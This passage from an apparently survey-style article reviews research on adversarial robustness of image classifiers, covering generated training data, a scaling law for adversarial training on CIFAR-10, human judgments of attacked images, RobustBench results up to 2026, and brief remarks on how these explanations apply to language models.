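The second term is the damage described by the linear argument, and it is small if the gradient is small. The third is the extra damage that curvature allows. An attack therefore does little damage when the loss is both straight and shallow. Linearity leads to adversarial examples only when the slope is steep, which supports the narrower form of the linear explanation. A nearly straight loss also makes gradient masking unlikely, because an attacker can then find the right direction from the gradient at the clean image.

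The order of the methods in the table means little, because the networks differ in size and the papers differ in other details of training. The curvature method looks worse when compared with adversarial training on networks of similar size. Two later versions of adversarial training gave ResNet18 networks a robust accuracy of 51.06% and 52.48%, and fast versions gave a closely related network 43% to 44%. The margin method is a kind of adversarial training. All of these methods keep the loss low for every perturbation within the budget, and all give partial robustness. This confirms that the vulnerability works through steep gradients and small margins, but any explanation of why ordinary training produces them would predict the same results.

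### More training images

Schmidt and colleagues proved that robustness can require far more examples than accuracy, so another possible remedy is more training data. Extra images do help adversarial training, even without human labels, because a network trained on the labelled images can label them. In 2019, a WideResNet-28-10 trained with extra unlabelled images reached a robust accuracy of 59.53%, although other changes in training probably account for some of its lead over Mądry and colleagues' network.

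Later work used diffusion models to generate the extra images. These RobustBench results all come from the same architecture, WideResNet-70-16.

| Images added to CIFAR-10 | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None (2020) | 85.29% | 57.14% |
| Extra real images (2020) | 91.10% | 65.87% |
| 1 million generated images (2021) | 88.54% | 64.20% |
| 100 million generated images (2021) | 88.74% | 66.10% |
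| 50 million images from a better generator (2023) | 93.25% | 70.69% |

The fairest comparison is between the first two results, which come from the same paper and show a gain of almost 9 percentage points. Quality seems to matter more than quantity for the generated images, since 50 million better images helped more than 100 million worse ones.

Results from generated images are harder to interpret than results from real ones. The generators learned from CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, and RobustBench lists the networks trained on their images as using no extra data. A generator cannot add facts about cats or ships that its training images lack, although its design builds in assumptions about what images look like. So the 50,000 images already contained enough information for a network to be much more robust than 57%, but adversarial training had not been able to extract it. The apparent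 shortage of data was therefore partly a weakness of the training method.

A shortage of images also does not explain why ordinary training gives almost no robustness. All the gains in the table come from adversarial training on the larger sets, and Richardson and Weiss's ordinarily trained networks remained vulnerable even with a million images.

### A scaling law for robustness

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, asked how far more data and larger networks could take adversarial training on CIFAR-10. They trained eight sizes of WideResNet, with 6 million to 316 million parameters, on 5 million to 100 million generated images. For generated images as good as real ones, their scaling law is

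$$L(N,D)=\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}+\frac{B}{D^{\beta}}+E .$$

Here $L$ is a loss that combines clean and attacked test images, $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ is the number of training images. The other letters are constants fitted to the results. The first term shrinks as the network grows, and the second shrinks as the training set grows. The last term, $E$, is the loss that would remain with unlimited network size and data. Worse generated images raise $E$ and make extra data less useful.

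According to the scaling law, the network and the training set should grow at about the same rate, and the best earlier network was too large for its data. Bartoldson and colleagues followed this advice and, with the same amount of computation, trained a network with 79 million parameters to a robust accuracy of 71.59%, compared with 70.69% for the earlier network, which had 267 million. Network size was therefore not the main limit at that point, regardless of what the law of robustness implies about fitting a training set smoothly. The largest network that Bartoldson and colleagues trained reached 73.71%.

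The law also predicts that robust accuracy will level off near 90%, even with perfect data and unlimited computation. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that human performance is also about 90%, and that reaching it would take roughly $10^{30}$ arithmetic operations, up to a billion times as many as their largest network used. Running them would take 25,000 of the fastest chips of 2024 about 3,000 years. The predicted ceiling suggests that too little data and too small a network are not the whole problem. If they were, the ceiling should be close to 100%, which is about where the best clean accuracy already is.

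This prediction is only a rough guide because it extrapolates so far beyond the experiments. It also assumes that the kind of network and the training method stay the same, so it describes the limits of current adversarial training, not of every possible classifier.

### When the attack changes the picture

Part of the missing 10% may come from the test itself. Bartoldson and colleagues collected the 2,629 test images that their best network got wrong under AutoAttack. Three members of the research team classified the attacked images and then the clean ones, and were 25 percentage points less accurate on the attacked images. If people got all the other test images right, their average accuracy on the full attacked set would be 90.46%.

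Bartoldson and colleagues judged 727 of the images invalid because they no longer clearly showed their original class. An image counted as valid if one person recognised it with high confidence, or if any two of the four test-takers (three people and GPT-4) labelled it correctly. In 39% of the invalid images, most of the people made the same mistake as the network, because the attack had drawn a recognisable object of the wrong class. Others had become too unclear to identify.

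Some of these small, blurry images therefore change class at 8/255, which violates the formal definition's assumption that the class stays the same. A classifier should not be expected to keep the original label when a horse has come to look like something else, so these cases do not need to be explained by faults in the network.

However, the invalid images account for only 28% of the network's errors. Excluding them raises its robust accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49%, and the other 1,902 errors are on pictures that still show their original class. The estimate of human accuracy is also uncertain, because the study had only three participants, all from the research team, and the attack targeted the network rather than them. The close match between human accuracy and the predicted ceiling may be a coincidence, since the number of invalid images depends on which network the attacker targets.

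### Robust accuracy in 2026

On 2 April 2026, the network trained by Bartoldson and colleagues still had the best result on RobustBench's CIFAR-10 list, at 73.71%. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) says the most robust network is one that adds a step to theirs and reaches 75.28% under AutoAttack. But an attack adapted to the extended network lowers its accuracy to 73.10%.

For ImageNet, the usual budget is 4/255, so the results are not directly comparable. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) reports a robust accuracy of 62.3% for Swin-L, a large transformer, and 60.1% for ConvNeXt-L, a convolutional network of the same size. Both figures come from a sample of 1,000 images, so each could be off by about 3 percentage points. A ResNet-101 with less than a quarter as many parameters reached 42.2%, but it also had a shorter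 training schedule.

Robust networks are still less accurate on clean images. Bunzel compared the adversarially trained networks on RobustBench with ordinary networks of the same or a similar design. The robust ones were on average 7.6 percentage points less accurate on clean CIFAR-10 images and 8.5 points less accurate on ImageNet. This fits the view of Tsipras and colleagues that accuracy and robustness conflict. But when researchers trained WideResNet-70-16 on more images, clean and robust accuracy rose together, and clean accuracy came within about 2 points of a similar ordinary network's 95.34%. At least some of the lost accuracy was therefore due to how the networks were trained and on how many images. A real conflict might still appear at higher levels of robustness.

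Robust networks also continue to classify differently from people. Reznik and colleagues used an image generator to make 1,008 pictures on which two robust ImageNet networks confidently disagreed, and asked 60 people to choose between the two answers. Seventeen other robust networks that were not used to make the pictures agreed with individual people 67.3% of the time, while people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. The four networks used to make the pictures matched people's choices about 50% of the time, but the design guarantees this average, because whenever one network in a pair agrees with a person, the other must disagree.

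Adversarial training has made networks much more robust without giving them human categories. The robustness achieved so far therefore does not require human-like vision, though further gains might.

### Language models

These explanations are harder to apply to language models. Bartoldson and colleagues worry that if even CIFAR-10 lacks a strong defence, making large general-purpose models robust may be impractical. Salvatore and colleagues suggest that getting a model to behave well on all possible texts and images may be harder still. If a larger language model turned out to be harder to mislead, size might not be the reason, because the model would probably also have had more training data. If a model became harder to mislead when it computed for longer before answering, its weights would be unchanged, so the improvement would show that the model can correct an early mistake, but not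 why the mistake arose. Text also consists of separate symbols, which an attacker cannot shift by 1/255, so the linear argument, which relies on many tiny changes, does not apply to it directly, and neither does a margin measured in pixels. The explanations apply best to language models that also read images, because an attacker can change the pixels in the same small steps.
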